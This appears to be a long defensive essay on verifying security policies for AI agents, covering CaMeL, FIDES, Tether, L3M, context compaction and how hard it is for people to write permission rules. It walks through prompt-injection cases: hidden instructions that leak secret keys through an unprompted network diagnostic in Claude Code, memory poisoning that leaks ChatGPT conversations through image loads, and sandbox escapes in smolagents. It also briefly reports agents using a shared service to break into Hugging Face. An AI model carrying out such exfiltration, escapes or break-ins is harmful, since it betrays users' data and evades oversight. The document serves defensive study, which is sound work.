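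The test finds no problem with the loose policy. The agent does send emails, so the stronger formula fails and the tool correctly reports that the contacts rule is not vacuous. But the outsider is in the contacts, and the formula includes nothing else that could distinguish him from the other contacts.

Whether a vacuity test exposes a false premise depends on where the mistake is. According to Purandare and Somenzi, vacuous results often point to problems in the model or its environment. If the modeller wrongly assumes that no mail ever arrives, the agent never reads any, *s* never happens, and the test exposes the error. But the model omits the scheduling add-on, so checking the model cannot reveal a leak through it. If someone added it, an ordinary check of a formula covering invitations would find the leak without a vacuity test.

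Vacuity testing requires a system to check the formula against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is unclear how to define vacuity for formulas alone, before there is a system meant to satisfy them. Nobody can write down a faithful model of a language model, but a policy author can substitute the agent from the threat model, which may propose any call at any time. The system to check then consists of that agent, the monitor and the tools. This makes vacuity testing practical for agent policies, though it will only find overstrict rules and some mistakes in the model of the system.

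### Where the errors were in verified software

Programmers were proving software correct against written specifications long before anyone was proving things about agents, so there is some evidence about where such guarantees fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful study. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the source code and specifications, and ran the servers with a tool that dropped, duplicated and reordered network packets and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked whether a bug in one system existed in the others. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and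 found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool overlooked a crash of the prover and reported every program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
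| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer arose because the proofs made false assumptions about how networks, disks or memory behave. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. A server that has stopped answering can still satisfy a safety property, because it never gives a wrong answer. All 11 bugs occurred in Verdi and Chapar, whose proofs were not meant to show that the servers would keep responding.

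Both specification bugs left the conclusion too weak. IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch that feature off, and the proof still went through. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not take the promised property to include single execution, and they added a comment to the code. In Chapar, an example program was supposed to check that a user who sees a post also sees the photo that goes with it. The check repeated the condition under which the program had reached it, so it could never fail.

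The researchers urge caution in generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. They concentrated on source code and specifications, and may have missed errors in other trusted parts such as the operating system. The errors they found lay outside the proofs, as they must if the proofs are sound. The more useful finding is that the errors lay close to the proofs, in the specifications, connecting layers and auxiliary tools. These typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on.

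Verification also seems to have worked where the developers applied it. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs among the 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems of the same general kind. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are mature products with far more features and the researchers collected the two sets of bugs differently.

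One of their explanations for this success does not carry over to agents. A verified program does something the proof was meant to exclude only if the programmer makes a mistake in the same place that the specification has a gap. IronFleet's weak specification caused no wrong answers because the programmers had written the feature anyway. An agent's policy lacks this protection, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent can search for and exploit a gap, even one that would do no harm in a verified server.

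Later work on cryptographic libraries shows a similar pattern, but the findings are more disputed. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification missed in two libraries, nine of them in code that the proofs did not cover. One caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, quotes the developers' reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Another post from the firm, *The Verification Facade* (2026), raises the count to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and says that they include wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which would contradict the reply. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but they agree that many things can go wrong outside the proofs. The developers' own account, Cryspen's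 *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, acknowledges several bugs in an older verified library over nine years of use.

Careful human review doesn't remove errors of this kind. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can write verified software. The researchers reviewed all 2,705 of its formal specifications by hand. They also let the agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong, and these proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. A specification that no program can satisfy corresponds to an overstrict policy, and a machine can detect it without knowing what the author intended. A machine can't detect a loose specification this way, because there is no contradiction to find.

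### A command that needed no approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a policy that was too loose. It asked the user for approval before running many of the shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it exempted some commands that looked harmless, including a simple network diagnostic. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this diagnostic could send out a small amount of data as a side effect. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys on the developer's machine and send them out with the diagnostic, and the agent would not ask the developer for approval.

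A proof of correct enforcement would not have changed this, because the rules themselves allowed the command to run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which sorts 11 attacks on agents by the security principles they violated, is consistent with this. It attributes this attack to excessive privileges and an uncontrolled flow of information, and does not list it as a case where an action escaped the check.

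A proof about the policy itself might have helped. The designers could have stated the requirement "after the agent reads a secret file, nothing leaves the machine without approval" and tried to prove that their rules guaranteed it. The proof would have had to cover every exempted command, including the diagnostic. But it would have failed there only if somebody had recorded that the diagnostic sends data. If the person who described the commands had also believed it was harmless, the proof would have succeeded on a false premise.

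A monitor can rely less on such descriptions by observing what each command does. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor from Google DeepMind. It runs every proposed command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It then translates the record into a short list of actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and makes the effects real only if the policy allows every action. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload but refuses the second, because labels on the data follow it from file to file. The monitor would also judge the network diagnostic by the traffic it produced, if the tracing covered that kind of traffic.

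On two sets of coding tasks, one policy with labels set for each task blocked every attack the researchers counted as in scope. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. That scope excludes attacks that act through systems the monitor doesn't trace and attacks that break no data-flow rule, so the 100% block rate doesn't cover them.

### When a proof relative to a policy is worth having

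An advocate of these systems can accept everything above and still defend the proofs, because a proof reduces the question of whether an organisation's assistant can leak mail to whether a page of rules is right. People can read those rules, argue about them and correct them. Without a proof, the organisation would have to predict how a language model will respond to any text that anyone might send it. Nobody knows how to do that, and attackers keep finding new attacks.

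*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an explicit policy lets people explain each decision by pointing to a rule, and check the policy against other requirements instead of only trying known attacks. They can also tighten the policy by removing permitted actions, knowing that this never permits a new one as long as the meaning of the rules and their enforcement stay the same, whereas changes to a model offer no such assurance.

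The defense is a good one, and the contacts example supports it in part. Once somebody suspects the contacts rule, they can ask a mail administrator who can add an entry, and get an answer in a minute. After the fix, the same trick fails however the outsider words his message. But nothing in the policy's text would have prompted the suspicion. "Every recipient is in the contacts" sounds reasonable, and a setting in the mail program makes it dangerous. So a readable policy is enough only if its readers know what its terms refer to in the office where the agent runs, or know whom to ask.

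The contact list also limits the guarantee that a policy can only get tighter. The policy's text stays the same, but the mail program adds addresses every day, and each new address widens what the policy permits. The guarantee holds for rules that refer to something fixed, but if a rule refers to a list that changes, someone has to control the changes.

Long policies are also harder to check by reading. Fonseca and colleagues observe that reading a specification can give developers confidence because it is often smaller and simpler than the program it describes. That stops being true when a policy grows to hundreds of entries with exceptions. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a language in which people can state theorems and have a machine check the proofs. An author can therefore prove that a long policy guarantees a brief requirement, such as "no network access after reading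 a sensitive file", and the reader needs to understand only that requirement. Sistla and colleagues state that the guarantee still depends on the monitor translating operating-system requests into the right actions.

Attempting such a proof can also reveal a hidden assumption. Suppose someone tries to prove, for the office policy, that the user's mail never goes to an address supplied by an outsider. The proof stalls at the contacts, because no rule determines where the entries come from. To finish, the prover must assume that only the user adds them. That assumption may be false, but stating it improves on the loose policy because the administrator now has it on a list to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checking programs, makes the general point that such methods move trust rather than remove it.

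Whether a proof exposes a wrong policy depends on who writes the requirement. A policy author who regards the contacts as safe may ask for a proof that mail never goes to anyone outside the contacts, and will get one. The requirement has to describe the harm in terms that don't come from the policy, and preferably someone other than the policy's author should write it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that independent review with concrete counterexamples found errors in specifications and trusted code that the producing agents' own tests had missed. It also warns that errors in specifications and in reviews may not be independent, so a review can overlook the same mistakes as the agent.

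Some harms can't be put into a readable rule. In the FORGE deployment that keeps an employee's reasons for being busy private, the policy relies on a language model to judge each reply. The monitor can provably refuse every reply that this model rejects, but keeping the reasons private again depends on how a language model responds to text that an attacker may have influenced.

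## The software and assumptions that must be trusted besides the policy

The model that judges replies in the FORGE deployment belongs to what security engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" doesn't mean trustworthy here, only that the guarantee can fail if a trusted part fails. The policy belongs to the trusted base, and an agent like the office assistant can add five other parts:

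- the monitor, along with the operating system and sandbox that keep the agent from bypassing or altering it
- the label machinery, which computes a label for each new value from the labels of the data behind it
- the interpreter, in systems where a model writes a whole program and other software runs it
- the planner, which is the model that writes this program from the user's request
- the tool descriptions, which have to match what the tools do.

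*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the agent's own model out of the trusted base and treats it as a possible attacker. Any trusted part that the model can reach must therefore withstand hostile input, just as an operating system must handle any request from a malicious program.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they seem like documentation. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe an agent that sends the public fields of a confidential report to Alice. One tool selects the approved fields, and the policy labels its output as public. If the tool's output includes a confidential field, the monitor will let that field out too, because changing the label doesn't remove anything from the text. The agent gets Alice's address from a directory, so anyone who tampers with the directory can redirect the report, as the outsider did with the contacts.

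### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL, a defense by Debenedetti and colleagues, depends heavily on its interpreter. In FIDES, the model proposes one call at a time. In CaMeL, a model writes a program for the whole task before the agent has read any mail. For the Project X summary, the program might look like this:

```
mail    = read_inbox(topic="Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
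manager = find_contact("manager")
send_email(to=manager.address, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and Garby and colleagues describe how the system works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program in a restricted version of Python. It never reads untrusted data directly, so the outsider's message can't add a call to the program.
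2. The interpreter runs the program and attaches a record to every value of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's name for these records is "capabilities", but they do the work of labels.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, a quarantined model like the one in FIDES reads the text and returns a value in a prescribed format. The summary keeps a record that it came from the mail.
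4. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool checks the records on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.
5. If the program fails, a retry loop has the privileged model write another one. The model may see error messages from the failed run, which CaMeL censors to limit what they reveal.

Writing the program first stops many attacks without any policy. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, an injected instruction can't make a payment if the program only summarises recent transactions.

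The planner can write code that removes this protection. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off, two attacks succeeded on this task because the privileged model had written a loop that turned the file's instructions into tool calls, which let whoever controlled the file control the agent. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in any of the completed runs.

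### Criticism of the restricted Python

Tallam and Miller object that CaMeL's restricted Python inherits three features that make a program's information flows hard to analyse in advance. With dynamic typing, a variable can hold any kind of value, and nobody knows which kind until the program runs. Exceptions make a program jump elsewhere when an error occurs, and whether it occurs may depend on a secret. Reflection lets a program inspect and change itself, which may let it bypass restrictions.

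Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose replacing Python with a small purpose-built language, but do not build it. The language would have bounded loops, simple conditionals and no reflection, and functions could not take other functions as arguments. Labels would be part of each value's type, so a compiler could reject a leaking program before it runs.

Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's interpreter and found faults in how it tracks information. A value can depend on a secret without receiving the secret's label, and some operations make untrusted data trusted without a written endorsement. The policy function then relies on a wrong label, even if its rule is right. The retry loop also runs outside the tracking, so repeated attempts can reveal a secret one bit at a time. They add that CaMeL's tracking rules have no formal definition apart from the Python code, so an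 auditor has nothing to check the code against.

Other agent interpreters have had worse faults. Hugging Face's smolagents library runs Python code that a model writes. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a fault in the library's restricted interpreter that let attackers escape the restrictions and run their own code on the host computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), the Spanish record of the same fault, dates it to July 2025. A few weeks later, OSV's *Sandbox escape in smolagents Local Python execution environment via dunder attributes* (2025) recorded another escape, caused by incomplete checks on attributes that Python uses for reflection. An attacker could exploit it with a prompt injection that made the agent write malicious code.

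An escape is more serious than a lost label because the attacker's code may then run without any monitor checking it. The smolagents faults make the worry about reflection more credible, but they don't show that an attacker could escape CaMeL in the same way. CaMeL has a different interpreter, and its model writes the program before the agent reads untrusted text, so it would be harder for an attacker to get malicious code into the program.

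Developers can also keep an established language and remove its dangerous features. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write code in Scala 3, in a "safe mode" that excludes reflection and unsafe type conversions. A capability is an object, such as a file handle or a network connection, that code must hold to perform an operation. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. If the type lists none, the compiler rejects any use of a capability inside the function before the code runs. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the same mechanism to programs with gaps that a model fills in. Code in a gap can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program.

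Both designs depend on the Scala compiler, whose capability tracking is still experimental. Garby and colleagues grant that a mature compiler is easier to audit than a one-off interpreter, but they point out that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* has no machine-checked theorem about the agent as a whole. Models have been trained on plenty of Python but none of a new language, which Garby and colleagues mention as a handicap for theirs.

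### What a machine-checked proof covers

A machine-checked proof can be about a mathematical model of the software or about the code that runs. Dongol's proofs, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, are about a model, so anyone who builds a real agent must show separately that it behaves like the model. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in the layer that connects verified code to the outside world, so this step deserves suspicion.

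Several projects from 2026 narrow the gap by writing the running code in Lean, where a single definition can be both a program and the subject of a theorem. They differ in how much of the agent they cover.

Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter as a Lean function and proved that it implements the language their security theorems are about. Their proofs represent the language model as an "oracle", a function that returns some reply to each conversation. The theorems hold for any oracle, so they don't depend on the model behaving well. In a live run, unverified code sends the conversation to the real model and passes back the reply.

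Their agent also avoids CaMeL's retry problem by testing its program on an artificial copy of the world until it works, and only then running it on real data. But the banking tools in their tests were simulations written in the same language, and the proofs don't cover tools outside it. Whoever adds a tool must still label its data correctly and put the checks at the sinks.

Other projects verify only the component that makes the decisions. Tether, the monitor of Sistla and colleagues, runs the same rules that its proofs cover. The proofs don't cover the code that translates operating-system requests into actions, so the researchers tested it by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs. They suggest that deployments needing more speed could run a separate version in a language such as Rust and test its behaviour against the Lean version, but the proofs would then no longer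 apply directly to the running code.

In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, a compiled Lean core checks every live call, while ordinary Python code translates the policy for the core, passes messages and calls the tools. If the translation contains an error, the verified core will enforce a policy that differs from the written one.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) at Amazon go further in *L3M* and write an entire agent runtime in Lean. A tool in L3M needs a token for each kind of access, and the runtime creates only the tokens that the agent's permissions allow. For example, a tool's code won't compile if it makes a network request without a network token.

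One of L3M's theorems is that a file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's own folders. It covers only the text of the path. A file inside those folders can be a link to somewhere outside them, so the runtime checks links separately when it opens a file. The trusted base still includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, programs such as Git, and the model provider's interface. Eisenach and colleagues say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. They proved properties of individual checks and argue informally that the checks work together.

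*PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, also combines machine-checked and ordinary proofs. Lean checks an executable interpreter for a single user, but the protocol for sharing trust among many users and the probability bounds have no machine-checked proof.

### Seven assumptions about the deployment

Correct code can still fail because of the environment it runs in. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy before the theorems apply to it. These assumptions concern agents that carry out a plan fixed in advance, but most of them matter for other designs too.

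| Assumption | What it requires | An ordinary deployment that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change steps | A coding agent keeps its plan as a to-do list in its context and picks each next step itself |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every tool call and every read of untrusted content, one after another | An agent uses a web browser that the monitor doesn't control |
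| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read | A mail program puts the open message into the prompt before the agent makes any call |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | A customer service agent tells the sender that it wasn't allowed to send a file |
| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | A chat window loads images from web addresses in the agent's answer |
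| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content | An assistant remembers earlier conversations |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources of trusted input | A calendar counts as trusted but accepts invitations from outsiders |

How much a broken assumption matters depends on the guarantee. The guarantee that every executed call satisfies the policy requires complete mediation, but it still holds if an attacker can see refusals. A guarantee about what an attacker can learn may fail if refusals are visible, and side channels such as timing limit such guarantees further. Dongol defines a stronger attacker, who observes refusals, for deployments where they are visible.

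A deployment can lose complete mediation even when the monitor has no fault. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this explanation for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared service to break into Hugging Face.

A single attack can also exploit several broken assumptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an untrusted document plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose address contained the data. The instructions persisted because new sessions didn't start fresh, and the data leaked because displaying an answer had an effect the attacker could observe.

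Trusted channels can also fail less visibly, through compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the agent's software replaces the earlier turns with a summary written by a model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. A policy that trusts the user's messages will therefore also trust whatever the summary kept from documents and web pages.

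Fei and colleagues measured the effect on Progent, a defense that derives its policy from the user's request. In one test, the user stated which account should receive the rent, and a notice from the attacker gave a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies derived from the user's own words never allowed it. Progent's standard integrations derive a policy once per session. The researchers had it derive a new one for each request because the agent finished only 12% of later tasks when the policy was frozen at the first request, compared with 68% when it changed with each request.

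A better summary would not solve the problem. Fei and colleagues prove that software given only text, with no record of who wrote it, can treat a forged notice differently from a genuine one only to the extent that the two texts differ. If an attacker copies the format of a genuine notice, the software cannot tell them apart. Fei and colleagues therefore authenticate each user message on arrival and derive the policy from those messages alone, while the agent still reads the summary. With this change, no attack succeeded in 40 runs. The software that authenticates and stores the messages must then also be trusted.

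### Interpreter errors and policy errors

An error in either the interpreter or the policy can let an attacker through, but preventing the two kinds of error takes different work. Developers write an interpreter once for many deployments, so a single proof can benefit all of them. They can also agree on what to prove, for example that a label follows the data wherever the data goes. A policy, however, has to be right for a particular office or task, and developers can't use a general theorem to determine who should be allowed to read Ana's mail.

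Suppose 1,000 offices use the same interpreter and each writes its own policy. For illustration, assume the interpreter has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable fault, and each policy independently has the same chance. The expected number of offices exposed is 100 in both cases, but the interpreter will expose either all 1,000 offices or none, and one update can repair them all. Policy errors will almost certainly expose close to 100 offices, even if the interpreter is proved correct, and each of those policies must be repaired by someone who knows that office.

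Policies also keep changing after someone has checked them. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which even a more generous permission causes trouble. An agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits:

- Before the change, the list reads "delete B once", then "delete A once". The agent can delete A and then B.
- An administrator widens the first entry to "delete A or B once". Deleting A now uses up that entry, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can no longer finish its task, but it can delete A twice.

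Machine checking can help catch policy revisions that break existing workflows. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions, and their Lean checks certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But the checks compare a new policy with the old one and can't determine whether either is right. They also certify a revision that lets the agent send a report to Alice twice, although the task allows only one send.

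CaMeL has a separate policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller warn that in a large organisation with hundreds of tools, this leads to duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend shared rules in a declarative language, which people can test and audit in one place.

Tests by Garby and colleagues give some evidence about which attacks still succeed when the interpreter is verified. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The interpreter worked correctly, but the agent's program had endorsed the file. Without endorsements the same attack failed, but the agent completed fewer tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36 with one model). These tests can't measure how often interpreters fail, because AgentDojo's attacks don't target the underlying software.

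Some of the trusted base besides the policy also needs repeated work, unlike code that is written once. Tool descriptions change with each new tool, and someone has to check Dongol's seven assumptions again for each deployment. Like the policy, these depend on local knowledge that the developers of an interpreter don't have. Permissions remain a local decision even in a system as thoroughly verified as L3M. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M lets a person give one agent both a project's source code and network access to any host.

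## Policies written by developers, administrators and users

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* names three people who might decide what an agent may do: the application's developer, an administrator and the user. Each knows something the others don't. The developer of a payment tool knows what it does with every argument. An administrator knows the organisation's rules, such as who may approve a large payment. The user knows what she wants done today.

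On Android, the operating system's makers define a list of permissions, an app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user accepts or refuses them. This division is possible because an app does a fixed set of things, but it doesn't carry over to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent's user states a task in her own words and may change it along the way, so no developer can declare beforehand what the agent will need.

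### A refund that nobody can write the rule for

Suppose the office assistant can also use the bank account of the user's small business. One tool lists transactions and another sends money. A customer paid an invoice twice, so the user asks the assistant to "refund whoever sent me money last week". The policy should allow this refund but stop a hijacked agent from paying an attacker.

The tools' developer knows that the `recipient` argument decides where the money goes. The bank fills in the sender's account number on each incoming payment, while the payer writes the reference text, so he can label the account number as trusted and the reference as untrusted. But he can't know which transfers the user will want. If his rule accepts any trusted account number, the monitor lets the agent pay anyone on the transaction list. If he requires the recipient to appear in the user's request, the monitor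 blocks the refund, because the user didn't name one.

The administrator can limit payments to accounts that the business has dealt with before. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested such a rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks, some of which also leave out the recipient, such as a request to send somebody "the difference". Under the rule, the agent may pay only people whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. In 288 attack cases, no payment reached the attacker's account. In eight, the agent diverted a payment to another payee in the history, which the rule allows.

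The rule also refused a legitimate payment, because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill that the user wanted to pay. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though 16 tasks are too few to establish that difference. Yu and colleagues attribute nearly all such losses across AgentDojo to tasks like the refund, in which the agent has to act on something it reads. They work for a company and have not yet published the paper in a journal.

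Only the user knows that she means the double payment. But she doesn't have the account number, and she may have forgotten the customer's name, which could be one reason she asked an assistant. If two customers paid last week, her request could refer to one or both. She also probably doesn't know that a payment reference can contain an injected instruction.

Together, the three could write a decent rule that lets the agent send money only once, only to an account that sent a payment last week, and only up to the amount of that payment. An attacker who pays in one cent to qualify would get at most one cent back. The rule would still allow a refund to the wrong customer, and it fits only this request. If the user asks the agent tomorrow to pay the plumber "like last time", somebody has to write another rule. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule like this for deleting the largest file and had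 to repair it twice.

### What phone users noticed and understood

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of how people deal with permissions written by someone else. Android then had 134 permissions. It listed the ones an app requested on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel.

For the first study, the researchers advertised an online survey inside Android apps and received 308 valid responses. Of the respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Even among the 42 whom a standard questionnaire classed as most concerned about privacy, only 40.5% said they had.

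People may misreport what they do, so the researchers also met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and, without mentioning security, asked them to find and install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 who had installed an app by themselves before, four looked at the permissions. Ten knew that the page listed permissions but didn't look at them, and the other ten didn't know it did.

The survey also tested whether people understood what they were accepting. Each respondent got three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. 21% of answers were correct, but 53% contained at least one correct option.

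Respondents often overestimated what a permission allowed. Android showed the permission to place phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents knew that it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the heading and ignored the smaller label beneath it.

Even the security researchers studying the system made a mistake. They wrote the camera question believing that the permission covered taking new pictures but not access to the photo library. They later discovered that any app could view and change the photo library without any permission, so the options they had meant as wrong were right. A policy author who relies on a tool's description can easily make the same error.

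A minority did better. A fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. A fifth also knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues hope that such people can warn others in app reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read. Reviews could also help people choose tools for an agent, but they are less useful for a request like the refund, because no other user has made the same request about the same account.

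An agent's user has a task in mind when she decides what to allow, which gives her an advantage over these phone users. But writing a rule is harder than accepting or refusing a list.

### Setting permissions on a file server

*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) tested how well people can write rules. The participants were 54 students of science, engineering and mathematics who used computers every day but had never administered a system. Each student played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders. After ten minutes of training, the students changed the permissions to meet a series of written requests.

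In one task, a student has to give a colleague called Jana permission to edit a handout. Jana belongs to two groups, one that is allowed to edit the file and one that is denied. Adding a rule that allows Jana by name has no effect in Windows, because a denial for her group overrides a permission for her. The student has to change the rule for the whole group or take Jana out of it, and either change can affect other people or other files. Many students added the rule for Jana and assumed that they had finished.

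The researchers compared the Windows display with a grid that shows what each person may actually do. They also compared the Windows method of settling conflicts with one in which the more specific rule usually takes precedence, so that a rule about Jana overrides a rule about her group. Eighteen students worked with each combination in the table, which gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly. In Kent's task, the reverse of Jana's, a group's denial has to override permissions that one member already has.

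| Display and method | All six tasks | Jana's task | Kent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows display, Windows method | 33.3 | 44 | 78 |
| Grid, Windows method | 41.7 | 11 | 88 |
| Grid, specific rule wins | 70.4 | 89 | 50 |

The grid alone added about 8 percentage points, and the change of method added nearly 29 more. *More than skin deep* (2011), the published version of the study, reports significant differences between methods in five of the six tasks. The grid's small effect is a little surprising, because Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, had found it far better than the Windows display in a test with 36 people. The later tasks all involved conflicting rules, which probably explains the difference. The grid shows a student that Jana still has no access, but the Windows method offers no simple way to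 grant it.

The easier method can weaken security, as Kent's task shows. When the specific rule wins, an old permission for one person survives a new denial for his group, and a policy author who overlooks it leaves him with access he should have lost. FORGE avoids this by always letting a denial win, which is safer for an agent that may be hijacked. But an administrator who wants to let one email through a general prohibition then has to weaken the prohibition itself. Reeder and colleagues warn that people who can't express the policy they want may settle for a more permissive one.

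The 33.3% figure doesn't estimate how often administrators get permissions wrong, because the participants were novices, the researchers chose tasks with conflicts in them, and the training did not explain exactly how Windows settles a conflict. The experiment also predates AI agents. If anything, an agent's policy is harder to write, because the writer has to consider where data comes from and what each tool does, as well as who may open which file.

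### Approving an action when it comes up

Many agents avoid some of this work by asking the user before they act. After looking through last week's transactions, the assistant can ask the user whether to send $400 to the customer who paid $400 twice on Tuesday. If she says yes, she has in effect written a policy for a single call, and by then the missing account number is known. She doesn't have to understand labels, and nobody has to foresee the request. Few approaches would work better for the refund, as long as she reads the question and the name and amount in it come from the bank's record, not the reference text.

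Policy writers also have to decide how many actions one confirmation covers. Yu and colleagues ran an agent on a benchmark of simulated airline customer service, where the airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes. Of the agent's calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% if one confirmation may cover a batch of calls.

The main worry is approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start approving all of them. In the coffee-shop study, three of the ten people who knew about permissions but didn't look at them volunteered that they used to look and had stopped. Another participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that track her location, because so many of them asked to. Felt and colleagues say only that the three may have experienced warning fatigue, and three people are thin evidence. Still, Android users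 saw permission warnings for about 90% of apps, and if almost all of those apps are harmless, ignoring the warnings rarely causes harm.

A user can approve thousands of an agent's harmless calls correctly and still miss the few that an attacker caused. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day on 250 days a year, and an attacker caused five of those 5,000 prompts. If the user reads one prompt in six, about the share of Android users who looked at permissions, she will on average read fewer than one of the five. The numbers of prompts and attacks are invented, and people may read a question about money more carefully than an installation page.

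Agents can ask users for approval less often if a rule covers the easy cases. CaMeL, for example, can send an email to a known and trusted address without a prompt and ask the user only about unknown addresses. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to a planner that uses both labels and endorsements to reduce approval requests without completing fewer tasks. It also describes Claude Code as combining permission rules, a model that assesses each action, and an optional sandbox.

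Some confirmation prompts protect nothing. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the airline's policy into rules, it attached the confirmation requirement to eight tools that only read data. A customer would have had to give approval before the agent could even check a flight's status.

When a rule replaces a prompt, somebody else has already made the decision for the user, who has no chance to catch it if it is wrong. This happened in the attack on Claude Code through a network diagnostic that was exempt from prompts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies human weakness in only two of the eleven attacks it analyses. It doesn't count this one, although it calls the exemption a mistake, so the figure of two probably understates how often people's decisions were at fault.

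### Willison's objection to CaMeL

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison (2025) quotes this passage in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and writes that anything that makes end users think about security policies leaves him "deeply nervous". He says that after two decades of working on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out AWS IAM, the system that controls permissions in Amazon's cloud.

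Willison proposed the two-model design that CaMeL builds on, and he calls CaMeL the first credible defense that doesn't just add more AI. But he doubts that ordinary people can write the security policies it needs. He also takes the paper's concern about fatigue seriously, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag.

One expert's trouble with one product is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the experiments. If technically trained students fail two-thirds of their tasks on a file server, there is little reason to expect an office worker to write correct rules about data flows.

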